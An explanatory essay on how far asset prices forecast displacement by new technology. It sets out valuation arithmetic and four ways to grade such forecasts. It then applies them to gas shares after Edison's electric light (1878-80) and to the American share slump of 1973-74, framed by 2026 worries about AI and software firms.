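# Asset prices as forecasts of AI-driven disruption

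## What a price can say about the future, and how to grade it

The price of an asset is what a buyer will pay today for the money it should bring in later. A share pays dividends, a loan pays interest and is then repaid, and a licence lets its holder earn money that people without one cannot. That later money is uncertain, so the price depends on what buyers expect, and economists, investors and journalists often work backwards from the price to infer those expectations.

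When Thomas Edison set to work on electric light in 1878, owners of gas shares had to guess how long people would go on lighting their houses with gas. Owners of software shares face a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026. They worry about displacement, the loss of earnings that an existing business, licence or occupation suffers when a new technology takes over its work. A price that falls because of this worry looks like a forecast of displacement. How good a forecast it is depends on how the price is formed and on the standard used to judge it.

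### One price, many futures

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, partly because today's dollar could earn interest and partly because next year's may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly mark-down that buyers apply to future money for these reasons, including a charge for risk. The present value of an asset is the sum of its future payments after this mark-down. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, the lecture that the economist Robert Shiller gave on receiving the Nobel prize, writes the simplest theory of a share price like this:

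P(t) = E(t) [ D(t)/(1 + r) + D(t+1)/(1 + r)² + D(t+2)/(1 + r)³ + … ]

P(t) is the price at date t, the Ds are the yearly dividends from then on, and r is a constant discount rate. E(t) is the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability as the public can judge it at date t. If the dividend is D every year forever, the sum is D/r. If it stops after T years, the sum is D/r × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^T).

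A business that earns 100 a year forever and pays all of it out is worth 100/0.08, or 1,250, at a discount rate of 8%. If a new technology were certain to wipe out the earnings after 20 years, the price would fall 21%, to about 982.

Suppose instead that there is a 46.3% chance that the earnings vanish after 10 years and a 53.7% chance that they continue forever. Ten years of earnings are worth 671 and perpetual earnings are worth 1,250, so the price is again 0.463 × 671 + 0.537 × 1,250 = 982. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell a certain loss in 20 years from a nearly even chance of a loss in 10. An immediate, permanent drop in earnings of about a fifth would give the same price, as would unchanged earnings with a discount rate of 10.2%.

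Discounting also shrinks distant losses. At a discount rate of 8%, displacement that is certain to come in 30 years takes 10% off the price, and displacement in 40 years takes off less than 5%. Ordinary market swings would hide either effect, so a steady share price is weak evidence against displacement that is decades away. Even a price that is exactly right from the first day keeps falling as displacement approaches. In the 20-year case, it falls from 982 to 671 after ten years and to 399 after fifteen, while earnings stay at 100, so the shares would look very cheap to anyone who saw only the accounts.

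When buyers expect growth, more of an asset's price depends on distant years, so small differences of opinion about those years can change the price a lot. Shiller valued the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for 2013 under two assumptions about later dividend growth. The index was worth 1,292 if dividends grew at 5.1% a year, their pace over the previous ten years, but only 669 if they grew at 2.5%, their pace over thirty years. It traded between 1,494 and 1,802 that year, adjusted for inflation.

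Shares have no closing date, but some contracts pay out only if a named event happens by a named date. Kalshi, an American exchange, sells such contracts, though they have their own distortion. Researchers at the Centre for Economic Policy Research found that traders there tend to overvalue unlikely outcomes and undervalue heavy favourites, according to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026).

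### Shares, loans and licences

The same expectations can move the prices of a company's shares and its loans by very different amounts, because the two pay out differently. A lender is owed the interest and the money back, and gets nothing more if the business thrives. Shareholders get whatever is left over, which may be nothing or a great deal.

Suppose the business above owes a lender 600, due in five years, and pays the interest out of earnings until then. Suppose also that everyone will know which future has arrived by the time the loan is due. If earnings are sure to stop in year 20, the business will have fifteen years of earnings left at that point and will be worth 856. It can repay the loan in full, leaving shareholders 256.

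In the gamble, there is a 54% chance that the business is worth 1,250 at that point, in which case the lender gets 600 and the shareholders keep 650. There is a 46% chance that only five years of earnings remain, worth 399, in which case the shareholders get nothing and the lender loses a third of the loan. On average, the lender collects 507 and the shareholders 349. The business as a whole has the same price in both stories, but the gamble shifts 93 from the lender to the shareholders.

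Loan prices depend most on bad outcomes. They are usually measured by the credit spread, the extra yield a borrower pays over a safe government bond, which widens when lenders think a bad outcome is more likely or expect to recover less if it happens. Because a loan has a due date, comparing its price with the company's share price can also reveal more about the timing and size of expected harm than either price alone. If a company's shares drop while the price of its five-year loan holds steady, the most likely explanation is that buyers expect the harm to come after year five, or to be too small to endanger repayment.

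A New York taxi medallion, a tradable licence to operate a yellow cab, has value because the city limits the number of them. Its price therefore mixes a forecast of demand for cab rides with a forecast of what regulators will do, and it can collapse without any new technology if regulators let in a new competitor. Licences also tend to change hands rarely, so Shiller's work on houses is a useful guide. Individual houses sell years or decades apart, professionals find it costly to trade in and out, and hardly anybody can bet against an overpriced one. Shiller and the economist Karl Case found that American house prices drift in one direction for years, whereas share prices move unpredictably.

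### The supply of buyers

The present-value formula has no room for the question of who happens to be buying. Shiller's lecture offers a version that does. Some investors ("smart money") calculate, and the rest follow fashion, habit and talk. Write A for the rest's demand for the share and φ for how much compensation the calculating investors want before they will take on risk. The price becomes

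P(t) = E(t) [ (D(t) + φA(t))/(1 + r + φ) + (D(t+1) + φA(t+1))/(1 + r + φ)² + … ]

When φ is zero, this reduces to the first formula. As φ grows without limit, the calculating investors drop out and the price approaches A. In between, a calculating investor has to forecast both the dividends and everyone else's mood, since a change of mood can cause a loss on a share whose dividends never fall.

Shiller could not measure A back through history, but later work has estimated something close to it, the effect on prices of money flowing in and out of the market. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, by Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, estimates that each $1 invested in the stock market raises its total value by about $5. They attribute this to most shares being held by institutions whose mandates fix how much they hold, which leaves few holders ready to sell when new money arrives.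 For a single company the effect is much smaller, about $1 for each $1 of buying, according to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), a commentary that takes the figure from their work. Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile* describes a related finding by Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon. Between 1926 and 2020, the American market tended to rise more on days when companies paid out more dividends, as investors immediately reinvested the cash. The dividends had been announced long before, so investors learned nothing new about future earnings when they were paid.

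A fund that must cut its software holdings can thus push a price down without any forecast behind the sale.

### Price-implied and actual probabilities

The 46% in the example above is a price-implied probability, which is not quite the same as the actual probability, though commentators often quote such numbers as the odds. Ignoring interest, a ticket that pays $1 if a slump comes next year and nothing otherwise may sell for 15 cents even if the actual chance of a slump is 10%, because people lose jobs and savings in a slump and a dollar is worth more to them then. The price-implied probability would be 15%.

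*Empirical Asset Pricing*, a 2014 survey by the Harvard economist John Campbell, builds modern asset pricing theory on the ratio between the two, here 1.5. That ratio can differ from one because investors value money more in some outcomes than in others, or because they have the odds wrong. The price is a product of both factors, and nobody can separate them by looking at the price alone.

Hull, Predescu and White found in *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums* that, for seven-year corporate bonds with an A rating, the default probability implied by the price was almost ten times the historical one. Reading credit spreads on threatened companies as plain odds of bankruptcy can therefore greatly overstate the risk.

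The price-implied probability is better for some purposes. *Market-Based Probabilities*, by Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recommends it to policymakers because it reflects how much resources are worth in each outcome. A forecaster wants the actual probability, which may be higher or lower. If displacement would coincide with a general slump, the price overstates its odds. If it would hit one industry while everyone else grew richer, investors would mind the loss less, and the price would understate its odds.

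### The case for prices, and how they go wrong

The argument for trusting prices is old and fairly strong. A person with better information about an industry can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price towards the value that information implies. Thousands of people do this, so the price combines information that no single forecaster has. Eugene Fama, who introduced the term "efficient market" in 1965, later defined it as one whose prices "fully reflect" available information. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that real markets come close to this.

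Fama also saw why market efficiency is hard to test. To show that a price was wrong, you first have to say what return would have been fair for the risk, so every test of efficiency also tests a theory of fair returns. Campbell's survey calls this the joint hypothesis problem, and it affects any attempt to grade a price.

Some evidence supports treating prices as forecasts. Fama found that one day's change in the 30 Dow Jones shares between 1957 and 1962 had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the next day's, which left little opportunity for easy profit. Shiller regards that as weak support, since a market driven by slow fads would pass the same test. Evidence on long horizons is more relevant. Shiller and Jeeman Jung took the 49 American firms with unbroken records from 1926 to 1976 and tested whether a high dividend relative to the share price came before a dividend cut. In a perfectly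 efficient market with a constant discount rate, the slope of that relation would be −1. They found −0.5, which has the predicted sign but half the predicted size. The most extreme case was Schlumberger in 1931, which was paying a dividend equal to 40% of its share price. Buyers had evidently concluded, correctly, that the dividend could not last.

The record is worse for the market as a whole. Shiller took the dividends that American companies actually paid after each date since 1871 and discounted them at a constant 7.6%. The resulting value rises smoothly, while the real index swings widely around it. Even in 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, later dividends were not low enough for long enough to justify so low a price. Critics replied that investors may have had good reason to fear disasters that didn't happen, and that the statistical test is unreliable when dividends have no fixed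 trend. Campbell and Shiller reworked the test to address the statistical objection and again found that prices moved too much, but the objection about feared disasters is harder to answer.

Paul Samuelson called the market "micro efficient but macro inefficient", and the evidence supports him. Tuomo Vuolteenaho split the movements of individual shares, relative to the market, into news about future payouts and news about discount rates. The discount-rate news had only a fifth of the variance of the payout news. A company's fall against its peers is therefore much more likely to reflect a forecast than a general slump is.

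Even so, a price can stay wrong for several well-understood reasons. Economists group most of them under "limits to arbitrage". Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.

Betting that a price will fall is harder than betting that it will rise. Pessimists must sell short, which means selling a borrowed asset and hoping to buy it back for less. Borrowing costs money, the lender may want the asset back, and for many assets there are no lenders. When nobody will lend an asset, pessimists can only stay away, and optimists set the price. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes one way around this, in which investors with little capital find and publish evidence that a company is overvalued so that existing holders sell. If nobody can short an asset that AI threatens, its price will probably fall late.

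Trading with borrowed money, or other people's money, produces the opposite fault. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) give the example of two equivalent contracts on German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the first and sells the second gains 5,000 marks once the prices meet. But the exchanges require a deposit of 6,500, and if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the trader immediately owes another 5,000. A trader who correctly spotted the mispricing but lacks the cash must close the trade at a loss.

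In their model, clients withdraw money from funds that lose. In one example, an asset is worth 1.00, but pessimistic sellers have pushed its price to 0.90 even though the funds have bet everything on a recovery. The sellers' pessimism then deepens by 0.10. The price falls by 0.14, to 0.76, because clients withdraw money and the funds have to sell too. Funds sell when the asset is cheapest, so in a panic its price can fall far below its value.

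Risk premiums, the part of the discount rate that compensates investors for risk, can also change on their own. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, model a new technology that starts small, so that at first its failure would hurt only its backers. As large-scale adoption becomes likely, uncertainty about the technology spreads to the whole economy. Investors then demand more compensation for risk, and share prices fall in both the new and old industries, even if there is no bad news about earnings. Pástor and Veronesi find this pattern in the railroad years before 1861 and around the internet boom, when the sensitivity of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index to the general market doubled between 1997 and 2002.

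Most buyers also have short horizons. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers picked the six prettiest of 100 faces and the prize went to whoever came closest to the most popular choice. A sensible entrant tries to predict what other entrants will guess, whatever they themselves find pretty. An investor who plans to sell next year has little use for a correct view about 2045 unless other buyers will share it by next year.

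### Event studies

Since so much moves a price at once, researchers look for the part that belongs to one piece of news. An event study compares price moves around chosen dates with the moves normal for that asset. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual steps. The researcher picks the event and a window of days around it, then takes an earlier stretch, the estimation window, and fits a line through the share's daily returns and the market's:

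normal return = α + β × market return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. If α is zero, β is 1.2, and the share drops 9% on a day when the market drops 1%, the normal return is −1.2% and the abnormal return is −7.8%.

One such day proves little, because other news may have arrived with it. Researchers therefore average over many events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 Dow Jones companies from 1989 to 1993. He sorts them by how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts, which gives 189 announcements of good news, 238 of bad news and 173 of no news. Each has a 41-day event window and an estimation window of the 250 trading days before that.

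Campbell reports that in many studies of how prices react to news, the price jumps at once and then shows no further drift, as market efficiency requires, though after earnings announcements it has tended to keep moving in the same direction. Shiller objects that the price would also jump quickly and then stop if traders were reacting to how they expect other people to feel about the news.

Another gap in the method matters a good deal for technology. As Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, news can change a share price through expected earnings or through discounting, and the price move alone doesn't show which. They therefore use government bonds, because a bond's payments are fixed and only the discounting can change.

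### Four marks

When investors' fear of a technology lowers an asset's price, that price can be right as a forecast in one respect and badly wrong in another, so it needs more than one grade.

Direction is the easiest part of a price's forecast to grade. The forecast was right if the asset's earnings later moved in the same direction as its price, after subtracting the general market's move from the price change.

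The measure of timing is lead time, the interval between the start of a price's lasting decline and the fall in earnings. Earlier drops that reversed do not count. A working forecast should have a lead of some years. A lead of zero means that buyers were only reacting to reported earnings.

The grade for size compares the fall in price with the present value of the earnings the business later lost. If a share falls 45% on the news and the earnings vanish 20 years later, an 8% discount rate justifies a fall of only 21%, so the price overreacted. A 5% rate would justify a fall of 38%. The grade for size is rough because it can be no more precise than the estimate of the discount rate.

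Cause is the hardest of the four to grade. A price forecast is right about cause if earnings fell because of the technology that investors feared, and not because of a recession, a rise in interest rates, too much debt or a change in regulation. Prices alone can't show this, so grading it also requires the company's accounts and some record of why customers left.

A false alarm is a price fall on news of a new technology that reverses because the expected loss does not arrive in the period feared. It scores poorly as a forecast, but it was not necessarily a mistake. In the gamble that opened the arithmetic, the business has a 54% chance of surviving. If it survives, its price climbs back from 982 to 1,250, even though the people who sold at 982 had the odds exactly right. Only many cases together can show whether buyers generally overestimate the odds of a loss.

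The sample of cases also has to be fair. Pástor and Veronesi warn that researchers study technological revolutions knowing that they took place, which investors at the time did not know. Scares that faded in a month leave little trace, as do technologies that ruined an industry whose share prices barely moved. A history built from the famous cases will therefore include too many large price moves.

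## Gas shares and Edison's electric light, 1878 to 1880

Gas shares were among the safest investments a Victorian family could own. A gasworks usually had a local monopoly, and by 1874 buyers were bidding up shares in new gas companies until the shares yielded little more than 5% a year, according to The Spectator, a London weekly. Earlier fears that electric light might replace gas had mostly faded.

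Investors' fear of electric light returned in July 1877, when Paul Jablochkoff, a Russian engineer, found a way to run many arc lamps from one source of current. Arc lamps, in which current jumps between two carbon rods, were far too harsh for a living room, but The Spectator reported that gas shares fell by about a twelfth on average, and by 16% at one company.

In 1878 Jablochkoff's lamps lit the Avenue de l'Opéra in Paris, and the London gas companies had to answer questions about them. Two companies held shareholder meetings on 2 October. Electric light in the avenue cost twelve times as much as gas. Street lamps took less than 1% of the gas sold in London, and sales for cooking grew every year. The Spectator's report on the meetings described paraffin as the more dangerous rival in the home. These points were a good defence of gas against arc lamps, but they did not cover an electric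 lamp small enough for a bedroom.

### The panic of October 1878

On Tuesday 8 October 1878, The Times printed Edison's announcement that he had solved the "subdivision" of the electric light, or how to split a current among many small lamps. It also printed a New York Sun article that put the cost of electric light at one twentieth that of gas, or 15 cents for the light that $3 of gas would give. The Spectator reported that many gas shares fell 5 to 10% that week.

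Investors had very little information. Edison had invented the phonograph, so people tended to believe him, but he would not describe his method until he had his patents. Nobody had traced the cost figure to anything he had signed. A leading article in The Spectator accepted that he had probably subdivided the light but doubted the price. It also noted that the gas companies had the capital to sell the new light themselves. Even so, it wondered why their shares had not fallen by half.

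They did fall further. The Lyttelton Times' *Fall in Gas Shares*, a list of London prices in a New Zealand newspaper, sets 25 October beside late August. These are the middles of the quoted ranges:

| Stock | Late August 1878 | 25 October 1878 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial Continental | 175.5 | 135 | −23% |
| Gas Light and Coke, H stock (dividend capped at 7%) | 132.5 | 110 | −17% |
| Gas Light and Coke, D preference stock (10% dividend, paid ahead of ordinary stock) | 202.5 | 185 | −9% |

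The H stock is simpler to value because its capped dividend could not grow. If it paid its full 7 a year, a buyer at 132.5 earned 5.3%. At that discount rate, a 17% fall in price would be justified if the dividends were certain to stop in 34 years, or if there were a 17% chance that they would stop at once.

Edison's announcement cannot account for the whole fall. In *Gas versus Electricity*, an article in Nature, the British electrical engineer Preece (1879) dated the start of the slide to August and blamed the Paris lamps, which had impressed English visitors. Edison's London agent reported a "panic in gas shares" on Monday 7 October, a day before The Times printed anything (*Telegram from George Edward Gouraud to Thomas Alva Edison*). The Spectator listed coal owners, cotton manufacturers and holders of Turkish and Egyptian bonds among the others losing money that autumn. Some of the 17%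 was therefore probably due to a general market decline, which an event study would have subtracted.

### Recovery, and then a working lamp

By late January 1879, gas shares had been rising steadily for several weeks, and Preece expected them to regain their August prices soon. He argued that subdivision, or running several lamps on one circuit, wasted light. The light of each lamp would fall with the square or even the cube of the number of lamps, so ten lamps would each give a hundredth or a thousandth of the light of one lamp alone. He called the reports of Edison's discoveries "unworthy of attention".

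In March 1879, the Irish Times' *The value of gas* already looked back on a "craze" that had frightened owners of gas property. American shareholders were alarmed too, and the New York Graphic's *The Gas Stock Scare* tried to calm them that February. Shares in both countries soon recovered, according to Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993).

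This reassurance was partly mistaken, because Preece was reasoning about lamps that divide one large current. Edison turned to a high-resistance filament, which needs little current, so one generator could feed many lamps through thin wires. Klein (2014) recounts in *When Thomas Edison Turned Night Into Day* that a carbon filament burned in Edison's laboratory for more than 13 hours in October 1879.

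On Monday 29 December, The Times printed a telegram from a correspondent who had stayed at Edison's house in Menlo Park, New Jersey. He had watched sixty lamps burn for seven hours. Two had burned for ten days without damage. Each lamp cost a shilling, gave as much light as sixteen candles and could be turned up or down. The correspondent put the running cost at one fortieth of the price of gas.

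On 3 January 1880, The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* put the fall in gas shares at 5 to 10% and contrasted it with the "mad scare" of 1878. A news note in the same issue put the fall at nearly 10%. But the magazine had also reported a fall of 5 to 10% in the first week of the 1878 panic, so the 1880 fall was small only compared with the losses that built up between August and late October 1878. Klein gives a larger figure, 15% over the month before Edison's public demonstration on New Year's Eve, apparently for American companies.

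The evidence about the lamp gave investors far more reason to sell in 1880 than in 1878, when they had a letter and a newspaper's guess. By 1880 a witness had seen the lamp working. The Spectator itself said that Edison had attacked the gas companies "in their stronghold", the private house. Shareholders had already lived through one false alarm, but that was not evidence about a lamp that now existed.

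The better argument for staying calm was about cost. The estimate of one fortieth came from a workshop whose steam engine was already running, and The Spectator suspected that it left out the wages of the people needed to watch such engines. It also noted that Edison had worked hard on a meter, which would hardly be worth having if the light cost next to nothing. The engineering press was harsher. One journal, quoted in The Engineer's *January 1880*, called a shilling lamp "simply preposterous". The lamp also could not heat a room or cook a meal, and the gas companies, as monopolies that had never needed to save money, had plenty of room to cut their prices. The Spectator guessed that gas could still pay a steady 5%.

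The doubters were right about cost. When British towns tried electric street lighting in 1882, most found it more expensive than gas, and many quickly switched back. The London district of Chelsea received a bid for electric lighting that was double its gas bill.

### What became of the companies

The public could first buy shares in electric light on a large scale in 1882. Kennedy and Delargy (2011), in *Shorting the Future*, followed 38 British electrical companies that issued shares that year. Shares in the best known, Anglo-American Brush, rose about 220% between April and June, then lost 80% of their peak value by the end of December. By 1914 shareholders in the 38 companies had got back 43.5% of the cash they put in, and 18 of the companies had gone into liquidation and returned nothing.

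Kennedy and Delargy track the wider market with three railways, three banks and three gas companies, and it hardly moved during the boom. A year later, in June 1883, Gas Light and Coke was the most valuable British company outside railways and banks, according to the journal version, *Shorting the Future* (2020). An investor who had sold gas shares in 1878 to buy electricity shares in 1882 would probably have lost more than half the money, despite being right about the technology.

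Gas shareholders may have been lucky that British electrification was so slow. Kennedy and Delargy's *The False Start* (2025) finds that it began in earnest only after 1888, mainly because of the 1882 crash and partly because of a restrictive Act of Parliament. But American gas companies still made large profits throughout the 1880s, although the United States had 235,000 arc lamps in use by 1890, against 700 on British streets. Shiman reports that in 1883 New York's seven main gas companies took in about $2.17 for each thousand cubic feet of gas, which cost them $1.18 to make. Some companies sold more gas after electric lamps arrived, because people who had got used to bright streets wanted brighter rooms. American gas prices halved between 1878 and 1890, but Shiman attributes most of the fall to public authorities and rival gas companies.

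*It's 1892, and the future's bright for gas lighting* (The Open University, 2017) includes a speech to shareholders in February 1892 by the chairman of Gas Light and Coke, which served London north of the Thames. He had reason to reassure his audience. He said business had grown by an average of 3.43% a year for twelve years, or about 50% in total. Around Bond Street, which he said had more electric lighting than anywhere in the world, the company's gas income had fallen by about 5% in two years, from £77,679 to £73,538. Across its whole district, gas income had risen by £92,000 in the last year. Only 2,600 people used electric light, fewer than 1.25% of the company's customers. The dividend was 12%.

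Six years later the dividend was 12¾%, according to Hansard's *Gas Light and Coke Company Bill*, the record of an 1898 House of Commons debate. Since 1876 the law had tied the company's dividend to its prices. It could pay 10% if it charged 3s. 9d. per thousand cubic feet, and a quarter of a point more for every penny it cut from that price. A 12¾% dividend therefore meant that gas had become about a quarter cheaper. This sliding scale gave shareholders a direct interest in the price cuts that would keep electricity out. Over the same period the company's capital grew from just under £8 million to just over £13 million.

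Selling electric light, the defence The Spectator had recommended to gas companies in 1878, played little part in this. Kennedy and Delargy describe Gas Light and Coke as a technologically weak company that explored electric lighting feebly and then looked for legal ways to obstruct it.

Better gas light and new uses for gas did more to help the gas companies. In the 1890s they adopted the mantle, a small mesh hood that glows white in a gas flame, invented by the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach. It gave much better light from less gas, and National Grid's *Competition from Electricity 1870* credits it with letting gas match electricity for lighting. The same history describes a move into cookers, fires and water heaters. Coin-operated meters, which Hansard mentions as a novelty, brought in poorer households.

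Electricity took over the lighting market in the 1920s and 1930s. British demand for gas lighting peaked in 1907, stayed level until 1920 and then fell by 80% in two decades, according to RMI's *How Past Energy Transitions Foretell a Quicker Shift Away from Fossil Fuels*. If it fell by the same percentage each year, it had halved by about 1929, 50 years after the panic. In 1919, fewer than 6% of British homes had electric wiring. At the end of 1938, gas still lit nearly 23% of the London and North Eastern Railway's passenger carriages, excluding electric trains, a transport minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1939).

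Gas Light and Coke outlasted gas lighting as a large business and kept trading until the government nationalised the gas industry in 1949. In 1976, about 65% of British households still used gas, according to Hansard (1977).

### False alarm, or right about lighting?

The 1878 fall in gas shares fits the definition of a false alarm. The Spectator had expected the revolution in lighting to take at least two years, and thirteen years later electric light had reached about one gas customer in eighty. Gas shares recovered in 1879, but the fears for gas lighting eventually proved right when electricity took the market. A recovery alone, such as that of software shares in 2026, therefore does not show that a fear was unfounded.

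As a forecast for the companies, the fall in gas share prices was in the wrong direction. Gas Light and Coke's business grew for at least the next twelve years, and it paid a higher dividend in 1898 than in 1892. Because the fall in prices did not last, it has no meaningful lead time. Crediting the sellers of October 1878 with foreseeing what happened in 1920 would be too generous, since anyone who acted on that forecast would have missed four decades of dividends.

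The H stock also gives a rough test of whether the size of the fall was justified. Its 17% fall would have been right if dividends had been certain to stop in about 1912. If they had been certain to stop in 1920, when gas lighting began to collapse, the right fall would have been 11 to 12%. If the stock had paid its 7 a year until nationalisation and shareholders had then received nothing, the right fall would have been less than 3%. The market overreacted under either of the last two assumptions, though less absurdly than the word "panic" suggests.

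The fall in gas shares in January 1880 was a better forecast. By the same arithmetic, a drop of 5 to 10% implies that dividends would end between 1925 and 1938, close to when Britain gave up gas light. The match was probably luck, since The Spectator expected shareholders to recover the loss easily and nothing in its coverage suggests that anyone was thinking decades ahead.

Investors who sold gas shares were right that electric light would replace gas light, but the losses they feared did not come in the period they expected. They treated the gas company as only a lighting business. Gas Light and Coke owned pipes into a large part of London's homes, and those pipes could supply stoves as easily as lamps. Its shareholders eventually lost the company when an Act of Parliament nationalised it.

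## The American share slump of 1973 to 1974 and the computer

Economists around Boyan Jovanovic proposed a technological explanation for the American share slump of 1973 and 1974 about 25 years after it happened, whereas London newspapers had linked the fall in gas shares to Edison's lamp within days. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic 2000), a summary of the economists' work, puts the total value of American shares at 113% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, in 1968 and at 45% in 1974. The ratio stayed near 45% for ten years, then climbed to 132% by 1996. The price of the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 times earnings in December 1972 to 7.5 times two years later.

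Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors in the early 1970s foresaw the spread of information technology (IT) and knew that existing companies were not ready for it. Share prices fell at once, although the firms that would bring in the technology did not reach the stock market until the mid-1980s. If they are right, prices fell more than ten years before those firms arrived, and the slump is the best evidence that share prices can forecast the spread of a technology.

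### How good news can lower share prices

Hobijn and Jovanovic's working paper (2000), an earlier version with the same title, contains a small model of an economy that makes only fruit juice. At first all the juice comes from apples. Companies own the apple trees, and their shares are claims on the apples. The ratio of the market's value to GDP is proportional to 1/(1 − β), where β is the value today of a dollar due next year. If β is 0.96, which means a discount rate of about 4%, then 1/(1 − β) is 25.

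One day everybody learns that orange trees will start to bear fruit in T years. Nobody can buy shares in the orange trees until then, because young companies take years to go public. The apple trees pay the same dividends as before until year T, after which competition from oranges reduces them. Buyers immediately pay less for the apple trees because of the lost future dividends. The orange trees already have value but no quoted price, so the measured value of the market falls even though the country has become richer. In year T the orange trees join the market, and its value relative to GDP returns to the old level.

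The fall is largest if oranges make apples worthless. The 25 then becomes

(1 − β^T)/(1 − β)

which is the familiar value of a business that dies after T years. Hobijn and Jovanovic set T at 12, because the market began its long climb about 12 years after 1973. The result is 9.7, a fall of 61%. They add that the real fall cannot have come about in quite this way, since the old companies were still worth a good deal after 1985.

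In the model, share prices can also fall because people who expect to be richer want to spend some of the money early, which pushes up interest rates. The paper sets this effect aside. Real interest rates did not rise enough in the 1970s and 1980s for it to matter much.

Hobijn and Jovanovic argue that large companies struggled to switch to computers because they had old equipment, managers who did not understand computers and staff with good reasons to resist change. A takeover could in principle fix these problems, but a bid was worth making only if the raider expected to raise the company's value by at least about 40%. Many badly run companies therefore survived until the takeover wave of the 1980s.

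### What happened to the firms of 1972

The model implies that new firms, rather than recovering old ones, should account for most of the later boom, and they did. The firms listed in 1972 lost more than half their value relative to GDP within a few years and never fully regained it, while the whole market tripled relative to GDP after 1985. Jovanovic reports that companies already trading in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise in market value between 1981 and 1996.

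But new firms always displace old ones eventually, so Hobijn and Jovanovic compared the firms of 1972 with two earlier generations. The 1972 firms lost their share of the stock market faster, though they also started with a larger share. After 26 years, all three generations held about half of the market. The faster loss is therefore weaker evidence of an unusual disaster than it first appears.

The comparison between industries is more informative. The model implies that prices should have fallen furthest where computers later became most important, and across four broad sectors they did:

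| Sector | IT as a share of all equipment | Fall in share value, 1972–74 | Share of 1998 value held by firms listed in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 17.9% | 44.7% | 80.2% |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 38.5% | 45.8% | 59.9% |
| Finance, insurance and property | 41.5% | 49.5% | 58.7% |
| Other services | 42.4% | 71.8% | 22.0% |

The pattern depends on the measure of IT. Hobijn and Jovanovic also give IT's share of spending on new equipment from 1974 to 1996, which hardly differs between sectors (all are between 30% and 34%) and is highest in manufacturing, the sector that fell least. They prefer the measure in the table partly because it fits the theory better.

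They also ran the test on 52 narrower industries. An industry with twice the IT share of another fell about 5 percentage points more. IT share and the later market share of the 1972 firms together account for about a fifth of the variation between industries. So the computer may help explain why some industries did worse than others, but this doesn't explain the fall they had in common. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, notes that every broad industry lost at least 30%. Manufacturing lost 45%, and its old firms still held four fifths of the sector's value in 1998.

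Small companies' shares beat the S&P 500 by a factor of 3.7 between 1974 and 1982, which Jovanovic attributes to large firms resisting the new technology. But Hobijn and Jovanovic's own table shows small companies outperforming by a factor of 2.9 between 1941 and 1945, when no new technology was displacing large firms in this way. The general idea that IT creates winners and losers has better support. Chun (2004) found that the fortunes of individual firms diverge more in industries that have invested heavily in IT, though this doesn't show that anyone foresaw the effect in 1973.

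### Oil

Most people who lived through the slump would have blamed oil. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, announced its embargo in early October 1973, and share values fell most in the last quarter of that year and during 1974. Real energy prices rose 34% over the two years and by 1981 were 2.1 times their 1972 level, as Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007) report in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*.

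Jovanovic has several objections to the oil explanation. Oil was too small a part of companies' costs to do such damage to dividends. An oil shock should also hurt present earnings more than later ones, which would raise share values relative to output. Shares in the industries that used the most oil did not fall furthest, and the shock of 1979 caused no similar crash. The argument about present earnings is the weakest, because it assumes that high oil prices would be temporary, and energy prices had not returned to their old level 20 years later. The argument about costs is strong. Wei's *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model* uses a model in which a machine's energy needs are fixed once it is built. Higher energy prices lower wages in that model, which protects dividends, and Peralta-Alva reports that share values fall by only about 2%.

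Alpanda and Peralta-Alva find a larger effect through a different mechanism. Expensive energy led companies to switch to energy-saving machines, which made their old machines obsolete. In the 2007 model, this lowers market value by 24%, nearly half of the actual fall. The journal version (Alpanda and Peralta-Alva 2010) lowers the estimate to a third of the fall, or more than half with government investment subsidies included. The mechanism also suggests why 1979 was different, since much of the equipment was already energy-saving by then.

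Their evidence from industries resembles the evidence for the computer. Stock prices tended to fall further in 1973 and 1974 in industries that later cut energy's share of their costs, with a correlation of 0.276, but heavy energy users did not fall furthest. Some of the machines that saved energy were computer-controlled, so the evidence for the two explanations may partly reflect the same change.

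### Can news alone do it?

Peralta-Alva tested the computer explanation in a model where companies can buy new machines, as real companies do every year, whereas nobody in the juice economy can plant more apple trees. This investment makes it hard for news about a distant technology to halve the value of old machines.

Suppose a machine costs $1 and better machines will arrive in 12 years. As long as companies are still paying $1 for the present kind, an identical machine already in a factory is also worth about $1. Its value can drop below the cost of a new one only if companies stop buying that kind. In that case, the country's stock of machines would have shrunk by about 5% a year from 1974 to 1984 as they wore out, but it grew by 27% over the decade.

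He then had the better technology arrive in 1974 itself, with productivity 50% above that of the old one. In the model, this can halve the value of existing companies, but it also sets off a boom. The share of output going to investment jumps 57% at once, and output grows faster than its trend until 1990. The actual American economy stagnated. The model matched the economy only when he added the slowdown in productivity growth to a third of its earlier pace from 1973 to 1989, and share values in the model then fell 20%. They also started to recover immediately, whereas the real market stayed low for a decade.

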